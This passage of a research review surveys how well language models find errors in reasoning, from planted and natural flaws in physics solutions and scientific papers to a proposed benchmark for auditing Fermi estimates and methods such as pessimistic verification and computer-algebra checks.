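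Models don't always defer to a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that model judges of factual questions often ignored a false reference because it contradicted what they already believed. But *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes judges that first answer the question themselves and then reject correct work because it disagrees with their own wrong answer.

A model checking a rough estimate seldom has a certified answer, but it may have a substitute, such as a published figure, its own quick estimate or a sense of what total is plausible. If the total agrees with any of these, the model could be less likely to notice a bad step.

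### Errors that leave the answer intact

The 24 solutions with correct answers but false steps most closely resemble a rough estimate whose total looks fine. Most of the errors were minor. Eight were in reasoning that the model dropped or later repaired, and seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

The remaining seven were numerical or algebraic errors that happened not to change the result. In one solution, a model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1. This case is the closest to a pair of cancelling errors in a Fermi estimate.

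On average, the eight auditors caught 57% of these seven errors without the reference answer and 55% with it, a difference of about one verdict out of 56. Seven errors are far too few for a reliable figure, and having eight models check the same seven doesn't make the sample of errors larger. For a single model that caught four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 25% to 84%.

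One of the two serious cases shows how a threshold can hide an error. The task was to count how many values in a set lie below 14. The model argued that two of them had to be exactly equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right. Many order-of-magnitude arguments likewise depend only on whether a quantity is above or below some limit.

*FindTheFlaws* includes a larger test of the same skill in computer programming. Recchia and colleagues gave models a programming problem, a proposed program and an argument about whether the program works. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument 77% of the time when the verdict was wrong, but the best score fell to 40% when the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. Human experts showed a similar drop, from 60% to 26%.

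The two sets contain different arguments, so the gap may be partly due to harder or vaguer flaws in one set. The low human scores also suggest that experts often disagreed about what the flaw was. Still, the programming result is based on about 300 arguments and agrees with the result from the small physics sample, which makes it more likely that a correct conclusion makes errors harder to find.

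### Planted and natural errors

Natural errors that leave the answer correct are rare, so a larger test would probably have to plant them. The tester would then know where each error is, and could choose its type and keep the original argument as a sound version for comparison. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make on their own.

Recchia and colleagues used planted errors for most of the science problems in *FindTheFlaws*. For one set, GPT-4 inserted an error into 95 expert-written solutions to university-level problems, and people checked and revised the results. For another, it drafted persuasive arguments for wrong answers to 191 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Specialists, most with PhDs, then rewrote many of the drafts to make the errors subtler.

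The table shows how o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, did on both sets.

| Set | Flawed, flagged | Flawed, error identified | Sound, flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level problems | 94 of 95 | 71 of 95 | 22 of 95 |
| Graduate-level questions | 183 of 191 | 118 of 191 | 85 of 191 |

The model flagged nearly every flawed solution, but on the harder set it also flagged almost half the sound ones. Its high recall doesn't show that it checked the arguments. Every flawed solution in the harder set supports a wrong option, and all but four in the other set end in a wrong answer, so the model could have rejected all but those four by solving the problems itself and comparing answers.

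Models also sometimes fail to plant the type of error requested. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, gave GPT-5 the correct answers and asked it for 100 wrong solutions, each containing one of five kinds of student error. A human judge found that 18 didn't contain the requested kind. GPT-5 did worst on "structural blindness", in which a student misses how the parts of a problem interact, failing in half of the 20 attempts. When GPT-5 replaced the human judge, the reported failure rate was only 8%, so automatic checks may miss many mislabelled errors.

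The main experiment tried nine set-ups and three combinations of models, and the best ones succeeded about 70% of the time. These rates are provisional because one author assigned all the labels, knowing which error each solution was supposed to contain. Slips, misconceptions and wrong methods were much easier to produce, with average success rates of 77–92%. The study didn't include unit errors or misapplied bounds. A missing conversion is probably as easy to introduce as a slip, while misapplying a bound requires understanding how a condition relates to a claim.

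Language models also tend to write simple errors that are easy to classify. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared errors by models with errors by real students. Two simple kinds of bug made up 68% of the models' errors, while 28% of the students' programs had errors that fitted none of the categories. Annotators mistook 84% of the model-written programs for human work and rated their errors as more plausible than the real ones. A planted error can therefore look realistic to a reviewer even if the collection as a whole is simpler and more uniform than a collection of real errors.

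Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) show in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that skill at finding planted errors can transfer badly. They trained small models to notice mistakes that a program had inserted into multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, then tested them on mistakes made by models trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
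| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors were fairly realistic in themselves. In multiplication, the program could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The difference seems to lie in where the errors occur, because a program inserts them at random while a model makes them where it tends to mistake a wrong step for a correct one. These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on the planted errors, so the gap may be much smaller for a large model without that training. Nobody seems to have measured the gap for rough estimates.

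Models also catch some types of planted error more often than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had six models that can read images check chains of reasoning about pictures. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of missing premises. An argument that misapplies a bound, like the hospital's, usually leaves out a condition and doesn't contradict itself, so a test that planted mostly contradictions would probably overstate how well models find misapplied bounds.

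### How reliable are the error labels?

With natural errors, someone has to decide where each argument first goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues did this in two independent ways. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate. The two methods agreed on the final answer 95.6% of the time and on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both marked a first wrong step, they marked the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

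The lead author settled the disagreements over 42 of the 237 labels without seeing which side had proposed which label. These included 16 of the 24 labels for solutions with a correct answer and a false step, so the results for that group depend heavily on one person's judgement.

Doubtful labels seem to explain only part of why the models were poor at locating errors. On 19 solutions where both methods and the final label agreed on which step was wrong, the models without the reference answer still found it only 38.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% overall. The errors in those 19 were probably also more obvious, so the difference is an upper limit on what better labels would explain.

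Planted errors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the sound and the flawed version of each science solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the official one for 91% of the university-level problems and 79% of the graduate-level questions. The best scores for models given only one version were 87% and 69%, so an auditor that scores 69% on the graduate-level questions may be closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

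An auditor could reasonably place the unit error in the hospital example in either line 2 or line 3, so the answer key should accept both. Line 2 leaves out the conversion from bytes to bits, but its claim that the archive holds 1 million gigabytes is true. The first false claim is in line 3, which divides gigabytes by gigabits a second and calls the result seconds.

### A direct test for rough estimates

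There seems to be no published benchmark for auditing Fermi estimates. The earlier Fermi studies that Fortuna and Bertalanič discuss measure how accurately models estimate, how well they judge their own uncertainty and whether averaging helps. None of these studies requires a model to find the flaw in someone else's estimate.

A direct test could use sets of three arguments that differ as little as possible. The table shows how this would work for the hospital.

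| Flaw | Sound version | Flawed version | Harmless look-alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit error | 8 million gigabits over a link of 1 gigabit a second take 90 days. | 1 million gigabytes over a link of 1 gigabit a second take 12 days. | 1 million gigabytes over a link of 1 *gigabyte* a second take 12 days. |
| Scale error | The hospital makes 300 scans a day, so the copy takes 90 days. | The hospital makes 110,000 scans a day, so the copy takes a century. | All the country's hospitals make 110,000 scans a day, so copying their joint archive over one link takes a century. |
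| Misapplied bound | No uncompressed copy sent over the link can arrive in under 90 days. | The archive cannot reach the data centre in under 90 days. | The archive cannot reach the data centre in under 90 days, because the rules require an uncompressed copy over this link. |

The sound and flawed versions form the basic pair. The look-alike keeps the suspicious feature of the flawed version but changes the facts so that the argument holds. An auditor that objects to any use of gigabytes without a conversion would catch the unit error but also wrongly flag the look-alike. The idea comes from Shah and colleagues, who paired each outdated citation with the same citation at an earlier date, when it was still correct.

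The test would proceed as follows.

1. Experts collect sound estimates with numbered steps, and two of them independently check each one. If 5% of the "sound" estimates contained an unnoticed flaw, a perfect auditor would appear to have a specificity of only 95%.
2. An editor plants one flaw in each and recalculates every later line, so that the arithmetic stays consistent and recalculation alone can't expose the flaw.
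3. Two other experts confirm that the flaw is of the intended type and list every step that an auditor could reasonably name.
4. The auditor sees one version at a time, each in a new session. It gets no reference answer and no hint about the type of flaw. The instructions tell it to ignore guesses that are off by less than a factor of three.
5. A catch counts only if the auditor names an accepted step and gives the right reason. Flags on sound versions and look-alikes count as false alarms.

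Separate sessions matter because an auditor that sees two versions side by side can find the flaw by comparing them, whereas a real auditor has no clean copy. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a related benchmark with planted flaws, such as inconsistent units, that leave the final answer correct, but it labels responses only as the better and worse of a pair.

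The test could give the same flawed estimate two endings to find out whether a model checks the argument or only its conclusion. With the unit error, the hospital calculates that the copy takes 12 days instead of 90. The ending "so the copy takes more than a week" would be true despite the error, while "so the copy takes less than a month" would be false. The faulty step is the same in both, so if a model catches it much more often with the false ending, it is relying on the conclusion. Each argument in a separate set could contain two errors that cancel.

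The test should also include some natural errors, to check whether the planted ones are too easy. Collecting them would take a lot of work, because if 5% of model-written estimates contained a serious flaw, experts would have to audit about 5,800 to find 290 flawed ones.

That is roughly how many flawed estimates it takes to distinguish 70% recall from 80%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, two models that audit separate sets would each need about

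(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

flawed estimates, and therefore 290 pairs. By comparison, if an auditor has a recall of 70% on only 24 errors, as many as the correct-answer group in the physics study contained, the margin of error is about 18 points either way.

The number can be smaller if both models audit the same pairs, because only the errors that one model catches and the other misses help to separate them. If these make up 20% of the errors, the requirement falls to

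(1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.1²))² / 0.1² ≈ 155

pairs. If the two models' misses are unrelated, using the same pairs saves nothing. Several flaws planted in one estimate also count for less than the same number planted in different estimates, because a model that understands one version will probably understand the others.

Measuring unit errors, scale errors and misapplied bounds separately would require about 465 to 870 pairs. Clinicians who reviewed medical answers for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. If two experts each spent about half an hour on a pair, checking them all would take roughly 465 to 870 hours of expert time.

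## How many errors do models find in whole papers?

In 2024, a study in *Chemosphere* reported flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils, and many people threw theirs away. The paper had dropped a zero in a calculation, which made the exposure look ten times closer to the safe limit than it was.

The study's researchers, from the non-profit Toxic-Free Future, estimated that contaminated utensils would expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day of a flame retardant called BDE-209. They compared this with the US reference dose, a daily amount that is unlikely to pose any health risk. It is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, which they calculated as 42,000 nanograms for an adult weighing 60 kilograms. Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, corrects the multiplication in McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas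 and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*:

7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day.

The estimated exposure is 83% of the wrong limit but only 8% of the right one. The exposure estimate didn't change, but the paper compared it with the limit, so a limit ten times too low distorted the result as much as an exposure ten times too high would have. In the original paper, the daily intake "would approach" the reference dose, but in the correction quoted in Popular Science's *Recent panic over black plastic started with a math error*, it "remains an order of magnitude lower".

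This was an arithmetic slip, the easiest kind of error to catch. But few readers know offhand how much BDE-209 is safe, so most would have to repeat the multiplication to notice it.

However, the exposure figure may have a weakness that recalculation wouldn't reveal. The figure relies on an experiment in which researchers kept pieces of black plastic in olive oil at 160°C for 15 minutes. Schwarcz objects that this hardly resembles using a spatula in a frying pan, and that people don't eat all the oil they fry with.

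Schwarcz found the lost zero, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), so its discovery isn't evidence of what models can do. The Black Spatula Project, named after the case, calls the mistake a "simple math error that even an AI reviewer could catch". That is very plausible, but a model looking for the error now has an easier task than a reader had before the correction. Whoever runs the test knows that the paper contains a mistake, and asking the model to check the arithmetic narrows its search. Newer models may also have been trained on reports of the correction.

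### The Black Spatula Project

The project is an open effort by volunteers to find out how many errors models can detect in scientific papers, how serious the errors are, and which models and prompts work best. They ran papers through models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, saved the prompts and results in shared spreadsheets, and looked for experts to check the reported errors. Some of the papers came from WithdrarXiv, a collection of preprints that their authors had withdrawn.

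heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, puts the number of papers analysed at around 500, the cost at 15 cents to several dollars per paper, and the false-alarm rate at about 10%. The wording that lennxa, in *ai checks papers for errors*, quotes from *Nature* is that the system "is wrong about an error around 10% of the time". This seems to mean that one flag in ten is wrong, which is a precision of about 90%. It doesn't show how many sound papers the system flags or how many errors it misses.

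Even at that precision, an expert has to check every flag. Steve Newman, the project's founder, said finding those experts was the project's biggest bottleneck. A similar project, YesNoError, analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months, but people still had to check most of the errors it listed.

Withdrawn papers also make a poor test of recall. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which the Black Spatula Project inspired, tested several models on such papers. But the authors' withdrawal notes often don't say exactly what was wrong, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has found the right problem, a difficulty that planting errors avoids.

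### Errors that break a paper's main claim

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They built the test in four steps.

1. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed the main claims of 623 papers and wrote one error to undermine each claim, for a total of about 13,000 errors.
2. The model that had written an error judged whether it was too easy to find, and the researchers discarded the easy ones.
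3. A fresh copy of the same model read the altered paper, knowing that someone had planted an error in it. If it found the error, the researchers discarded that one too.
4. From the papers that still compiled, they kept one error per paper for each of the two models. This left 713 flawed papers, some of them different versions of the same original.

Five models then read the flawed papers and listed up to ten passages as having the most serious errors, in order of importance. GPT 5 did best. It listed the faulty passage in 39.1% of cases, ranked it in the top three in 19.2%, and ranked it first in 9.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, listing the faulty passage in 19.8% of cases.

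These figures are low partly because the test was filtered to remove easier errors. In step 3, GPT 5 found about 53% of the errors it had written that had survived the earlier filters, and these were removed. It later found 31% of the remaining ones and 44% of the errors written by Gemini, which had not gone through GPT 5's filter. Xi and colleagues found that the removed errors included trivial mathematical errors, direct contradictions and violations of well-known principles. The filters would probably also have removed an error like the lost zero in the black plastic paper.

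About half of the remaining errors concern a paper's assumptions. This category is the closest to misapplied bounds, but it is much broader. There is no separate category for units or scale.

### Mistakes in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for objective mistakes already in published papers, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. Their checker used GPT-5 twice, first to list possible mistakes and then to remove false alarms and mark which mistakes might affect a paper's results or mislead its readers. A separate step proposed corrections. The whole process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

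The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, an average of 4.7 per paper. Whether a paper was flagged is therefore almost useless for judging whether its conclusions are sound.

To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers that the checker had marked as containing a potentially serious mistake. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false alarms, almost one per paper. The researchers judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be serious, and the checker had marked 62 of them as serious.

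Some false alarms came from converting the papers to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, so an error proportional to 1/√n appeared to be proportional to 1/n. With 10,000 samples, that changes 0.01 to 0.0001, and the checker flagged a hundredfold mistake that was not in the original paper.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them overall. It found 67% of the errors in mathematics, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in text and 54% in cross-references. With only 90 errors, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

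The checker proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the corrections were right. The paper's figure of 75.8% is the share of proposed corrections that were right. The checker proposed a right correction for 65% of all 240 mistakes.

Two of the mistakes the checker found in published papers are especially relevant to order-of-magnitude arguments. One paper said a dataset had 30 million word pairs when it has about 0.3 million, which is two orders of magnitude too many. The checker couldn't search the web, so the correct size must have come from its training. Outside knowledge also exposed the Cerrillos water figure, and in the dataset case a model used such knowledge without being asked about that number.

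The other is a misapplied bound in a paper on control systems. The proof was meant to bound the error for a policy that always picks one particular action, using data from actions chosen uniformly at random. It assumed a fixed upper bound on the ratio between the two probability densities. If the actions are numbers between 0 and 1, a policy that spreads its choices evenly over a range of 0.01 has 100 times the uniform density there. The ratio grows as the range narrows, and it has no upper bound for a policy that picks a single exact number. According to the human reviewer, the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

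Models can therefore find both kinds of flaw in real papers, at least occasionally. Neither example shows how many similar flaws the checker missed.

### Why the two studies look so different

Bianchi and colleagues' 83% is precision, while Xi and colleagues' 39% is recall for a model limited to ten passages, so the two figures measure different things. If a paper contains five small mistakes and one that destroys its main claim, a checker that reports only four of the small mistakes has perfect precision but misses the most important one.

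Bianchi and colleagues' recall of 60% is the better comparison. The remaining gap is probably due in large part to differences in the errors. Those in their study included miscalculations, wrong citations and typos in formulas, many of which a reader can spot within a sentence or an equation. The errors in *FLAWS* had to undermine a central claim, fit the surrounding text and go undetected by a model checking for them.

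The two studies also count natural mistakes differently. When Bianchi and colleagues measured precision, they counted finding any genuine mistake as a success, and most papers contained several. *FLAWS* counted only the planted error, so a correct objection to some other mistake scored nothing and used up one of the ten places.

### How much better are newer models?

The results from 2026 are higher, but they come from different tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, more than any other system, for about $0.30 per paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and Litvak gives its best result as 71.6%.

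The rise from 39% to 71% does not measure progress alone, because each test's final score depends on when the researchers stopped making it harder. Litvak replaced his first set of errors with a harder one after models found nearly all of them. Xi and colleagues kept an error only if the model that wrote it could not find it.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it found. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct, so the study provides no estimate of precision.

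*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. Language models planted 357 errors of different types and severities in 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows the share of errors found by three models with detailed checking instructions, and by Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines several models with calculation software.

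| System | Numerics, astrophysics | Numerics, machine learning | Mathematics, astrophysics | Mathematics, machine learning | Citations, astrophysics | Citations, machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 91% | 76% | 91% | 18% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 84% | 55% | 78% | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 58% | 45% | 62% | 11% | 27% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 91% | 74% | 78% | 47% | 53% |

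Each figure is based on 40 to 45 errors, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Still, the best systems clearly found most of the numerical errors. Across all error types, the three strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors.

Citation errors were harder to find, and they matter for rough estimates because many inputs come from other people's work. Some of the planted errors misquoted a value from a cited paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical did much better than the single models because it downloaded the cited papers and compared them with the claims. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew more of the literature. Checking an estimate that takes its inputs from obscure government documents is probably closer to the astrophysics case, or harder.

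For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. But mathematical flags were much less reliable. Across the systems based on leading models, 30% of mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A person who relied on such a system to check calculations would therefore spend a lot of time on false objections.

Those two percentages are uncertain. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to determine which mathematical flags were false, and it may have rejected some correct ones. They also used language models to determine whether each review had found a planted error, and compared the results with a person's judgments for only one paper.

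GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model. GPT-6.1 Sol, which flagged 148 of 150 flawed medical-physics worksheets, might find more errors in whole papers than GPT-5.5. But the worksheets were much shorter than whole papers, and each contained a single calculation to check.

### What these tests leave out

The whole-paper results mostly use broad categories such as "numerics" and "mathematics", so they are hard to apply to unit errors, scale errors and misapplied bounds. Many of the planted numerical errors are also too small to matter in a rough estimate. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the speed-up is 2.5-fold in the abstract and 2.25-fold in the results, a difference of 0.05 orders of magnitude.

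A model can find that error by comparing two parts of the paper. It could also have found the lost zero in the black plastic paper this way, because the product didn't match the inputs on the page. The Cerrillos figure contradicted nothing in the book, so a model that is good at spotting inconsistencies could still have missed it.

Failure to notice missing information may be the models' most serious weakness in finding misapplied bounds. In Litvak's combined results, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. One paper was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, which readers need to judge whether the results were selected. No system flagged the omission. The flaw in the hospital's misapplied bound is also an omission.

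*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports unit and scale errors separately, but it tests datasets extracted from materials papers, not whole papers. The researchers planted errors in the data and combined three checks: whether related quantities satisfy known physical equations, whether different reports on the same material agree, and whether a language model flags a record. Together, these caught every unit or scale error and 81% of all errors, with a precision of 85%. The model alone caught 72% of all errors and flagged 2.5% of the clean records.

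The perfect score is encouraging, but it came from the combined method. A unit error usually moves a value far from other measurements of the same property, so comparing reports is a powerful check. Someone making a Fermi estimate often has only one source for an input, or none, and so can't make this comparison.

### Do human reviewers do any better?

Human reviewers also miss many errors. Xi and colleagues point to controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* on papers that each contained nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper.

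That is much lower than the 60–80% that the better systems achieved on other tests, but the tasks differ too much to show that models are better reviewers. The *BMJ* errors were mostly faults in the design, analysis or interpretation of a medical trial, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Many of the errors in the model tests were wrong numbers or formulas. A fair comparison would give people and models the same papers and instructions, and would count false alarms from both.

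Missing most errors is also less harmful in peer review than in an audit of a rough estimate. A reviewer who finds three of nine major errors may already have good reason to reject the paper. If an estimate has only one serious flaw, an auditor who misses it will approve the wrong conclusion.

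## Which methods make a model a better auditor?

The models that found most of the planted errors in whole papers had detailed instructions to look for errors. When asked only to review the paper, the same models usually found far fewer.

### Ask for errors, not for a review

In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) found early on that language models gave more useful responses to targeted questions than to a request to write a review. They then wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one deliberate error each and asked GPT-4 whether any claim was false. GPT-4 caught 7 of the errors in at least one of nine responses. The six papers with missed errors didn't contain a full proof, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see the mistake.

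One of the prompts included a false bound as a worked example. In it, an imaginary paper claims that searching a sorted list of m numbers takes at least √m comparisons in the worst case. Binary search, which halves the list at each step, needs only about log₂ m. For a million numbers, that is 20 comparisons instead of the claimed minimum of 1,000.

Zubeldia and colleagues made a similar comparison with much stronger models. Their shortest prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report. A 471-word prompt had instructions to check citations, numbers, mathematics and logic, with a brief example of each, and the longest prompt was 978 lines long. The table shows the share of all planted errors that each model found.

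| Model | Field | One sentence | 471 words | 978 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60% | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 64% | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 37% | 52% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 44% | 66% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 12% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11% | 49% | 51% |

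Most of the gain came from telling the model what kinds of error to look for. The extra instructions in the longest prompt usually added little, except for Gemini in astrophysics.

The effect on false alarms is less clear. On unaltered machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 flags were false with the shortest prompt (9%), compared with 9 of 69 with the longest (13%). The number of false flags fell but their share rose because the longest prompt produced fewer general comments, which are rarely wrong.

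Such instructions also help weak models, though their detection rates start low. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an instruction to compare numbers and claims across the paper raised the detection rate of two older open-weight models from 12% to 22%.

A prompt can name any of the four flaws in the hospital example: arithmetic errors, unit errors, scale errors and misapplied bounds. But the errors planted in these experiments were mostly contradictions and faulty formulas, so the results are better evidence about arithmetic and unit errors than about misapplied bounds.

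### Reject the argument if any check objects

A model may miss an error on one run and catch it on another. Pessimistic verification therefore runs several checks and rejects the argument if any of them reports an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues tested this method on mathematical proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025).

Suppose each check catches 40% of flawed arguments and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If five checks are independent, then together they have

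recall = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

A majority vote among the same five checks would have a recall of only 0.32, compared with 0.40 for a single check, because at least three of the five would have to catch the same error. This may be why Huang and colleagues found that majority voting had almost no effect, while pessimistic verification clearly improved error detection.

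When most arguments are sound, the extra recall brings many more false alarms. If 50 arguments in 1,000 are flawed, a single check flags 20 flawed arguments and about 48 sound ones. Five checks flag 46 flawed and about 215 sound ones, so the share of correct flags drops from 30% to 18%.

In the simplest version of the method, the model examines the whole proof in every check. In another version, it closely examines a few assigned lines in each check. The most efficient version checks the whole proof first, then halves, then quarters, and stops as soon as a check finds an error. The model always sees the full proof for context, unlike the auditors in the physics experiment that did slightly worse when the later steps were hidden.

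Pessimistic verification produced few false alarms with strong models. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in 9 cases and a minor problem in another 9, and only 2 of its objections were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 13 of 15 objections were baseless. One of the three test sets is weak evidence for the method, because GPT-5 used the same method to label it.

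### Why five checks may be worth little more than one

The calculation above assumes that the checks are independent, which is unrealistic for five runs of one model. Suppose the model cannot detect half of all errors but catches each of the others 80% of the time. A single check still has a recall of 40%. Five checks catch nearly all the detectable errors, so their recall is 50% rather than the 92% expected if they were independent.

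False alarms can overlap in the same way. They might all come from the 6.25% of sound arguments that look suspicious to the model, with each check flagging any such argument 80% of the time. Five checks would then raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 6%. The worst combination is shared blind spots with independent false alarms, which would give a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 23%.

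*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that later checks add so little because the errors that survive early checks are mostly ones the model is bad at seeing. In the example with 50 flawed arguments, the first check misses 30, and the model never notices the error in 25 of those, so a second check would catch only 4 more.

Tests on real models suggest that repeated runs often find the same errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same psychology papers, and the repeats found no new errors, although he didn't try varying the temperature. Together, though, the different general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 planted errors, 20 more than the best single system. The nine configurations he lists also made 3,211 comments, which somebody would have to check.

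*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a smaller gain of the same kind. Two reviews by one model in separate sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after the fact and the number of errors a single review found varied from 29 to 56 between runs of the same model.

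Other rules for combining checks run into the same problem. In simulations, *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) found that a majority vote of five raised balanced accuracy by 11 points when the checks were independent, but by only 5 when their errors had a common cause in the prompt, and in the worst case lowered accuracy by 1 point. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that groups of verifiers from one model family gained about 1 to 3 points over a typical member. Debate among estimators doesn't solve this either, since it made their answers converge without making them much more accurate.

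Pessimistic verification can therefore find one of the four flaws only if a single check sometimes catches it. Huang and colleagues prompt the model to check whether each theorem's conditions hold and whether the proof adds assumptions. Their results don't separate these flaws from others, so it is unclear how much these instructions help with misapplied bounds.

Their prompts also tell the model to accept a proof whose only faults are minor and easy to fix. An audit of rough estimates would need a similar rule for harmless approximations.

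### Let a program check the local steps

Ordinary software is a useful second auditor because it doesn't miss the same errors as a language model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses such software to check equations while a model is still writing its solution.

1. A program picks out each equation as soon as the model completes it.
2. A computer algebra system calculates both sides, substituting sample numbers for any variables.
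3. If the sides differ, the program deletes everything after the false equation and adds a note that the line is wrong, with the two values.
4. The model continues from the note. The program intervenes at most three times per question.

On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, this method raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models' answers became 6–7% longer.

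These are gains in solving problems, but the program would have low specificity as an auditor. Without intervention, 38% of Qwen3-30B's answers were wrong, but more than half of all its answers contained an equation that the program would flag. Depending on the model, the program found such an equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers. Even if it flagged 72% of Qwen3-30B's wrong answers, it would also have flagged about two fifths of the correct ones. Some of those flags presumably concern slips that the model later repaired, and others equations that hold only under the problem's assumptions. A flag is a good reason to recheck a line, but not to reject the argument.

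In the hospital example, the program would catch the claim that 8,000,000 / 86,400 is 9. It might also reject the correct version, which rounds 92.6 to 90, so it would need a tolerance of perhaps 20% for rough estimates. It would have to track units through the calculation to catch the missing conversion from bytes to bits. A checker that only compares dimensions, like the one in *AI Buckingham*, would miss this error because bytes and bits have the same dimension.

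Local checks can't catch the other two flaws. The program would accept 110,000 scans a day as an input, and the claim that the archive can't arrive sooner by van contains no equation to test. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that local checks can't establish whether a solution answers the right question or starts from valid premises.

A model with access to such tools may not use them. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs. With the longest prompt, it wrote 21 Python scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found 42%, compared with 56% without tools. It also never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. An audit procedure should therefore require each check and record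 its result.

### Use the field's own consistency tests

Programs can test more than equations. *DUALITYCERT* (Yu, 2026) deals with Seiberg duality, the idea that two different theories of particles and forces describe the same physics at low energies. Physicists have supported such claims mainly with consistency tests rather than formal proofs. For example, they check that certain sums over the particles' charges are the same in both theories. Yu's program runs a set of these tests exactly.

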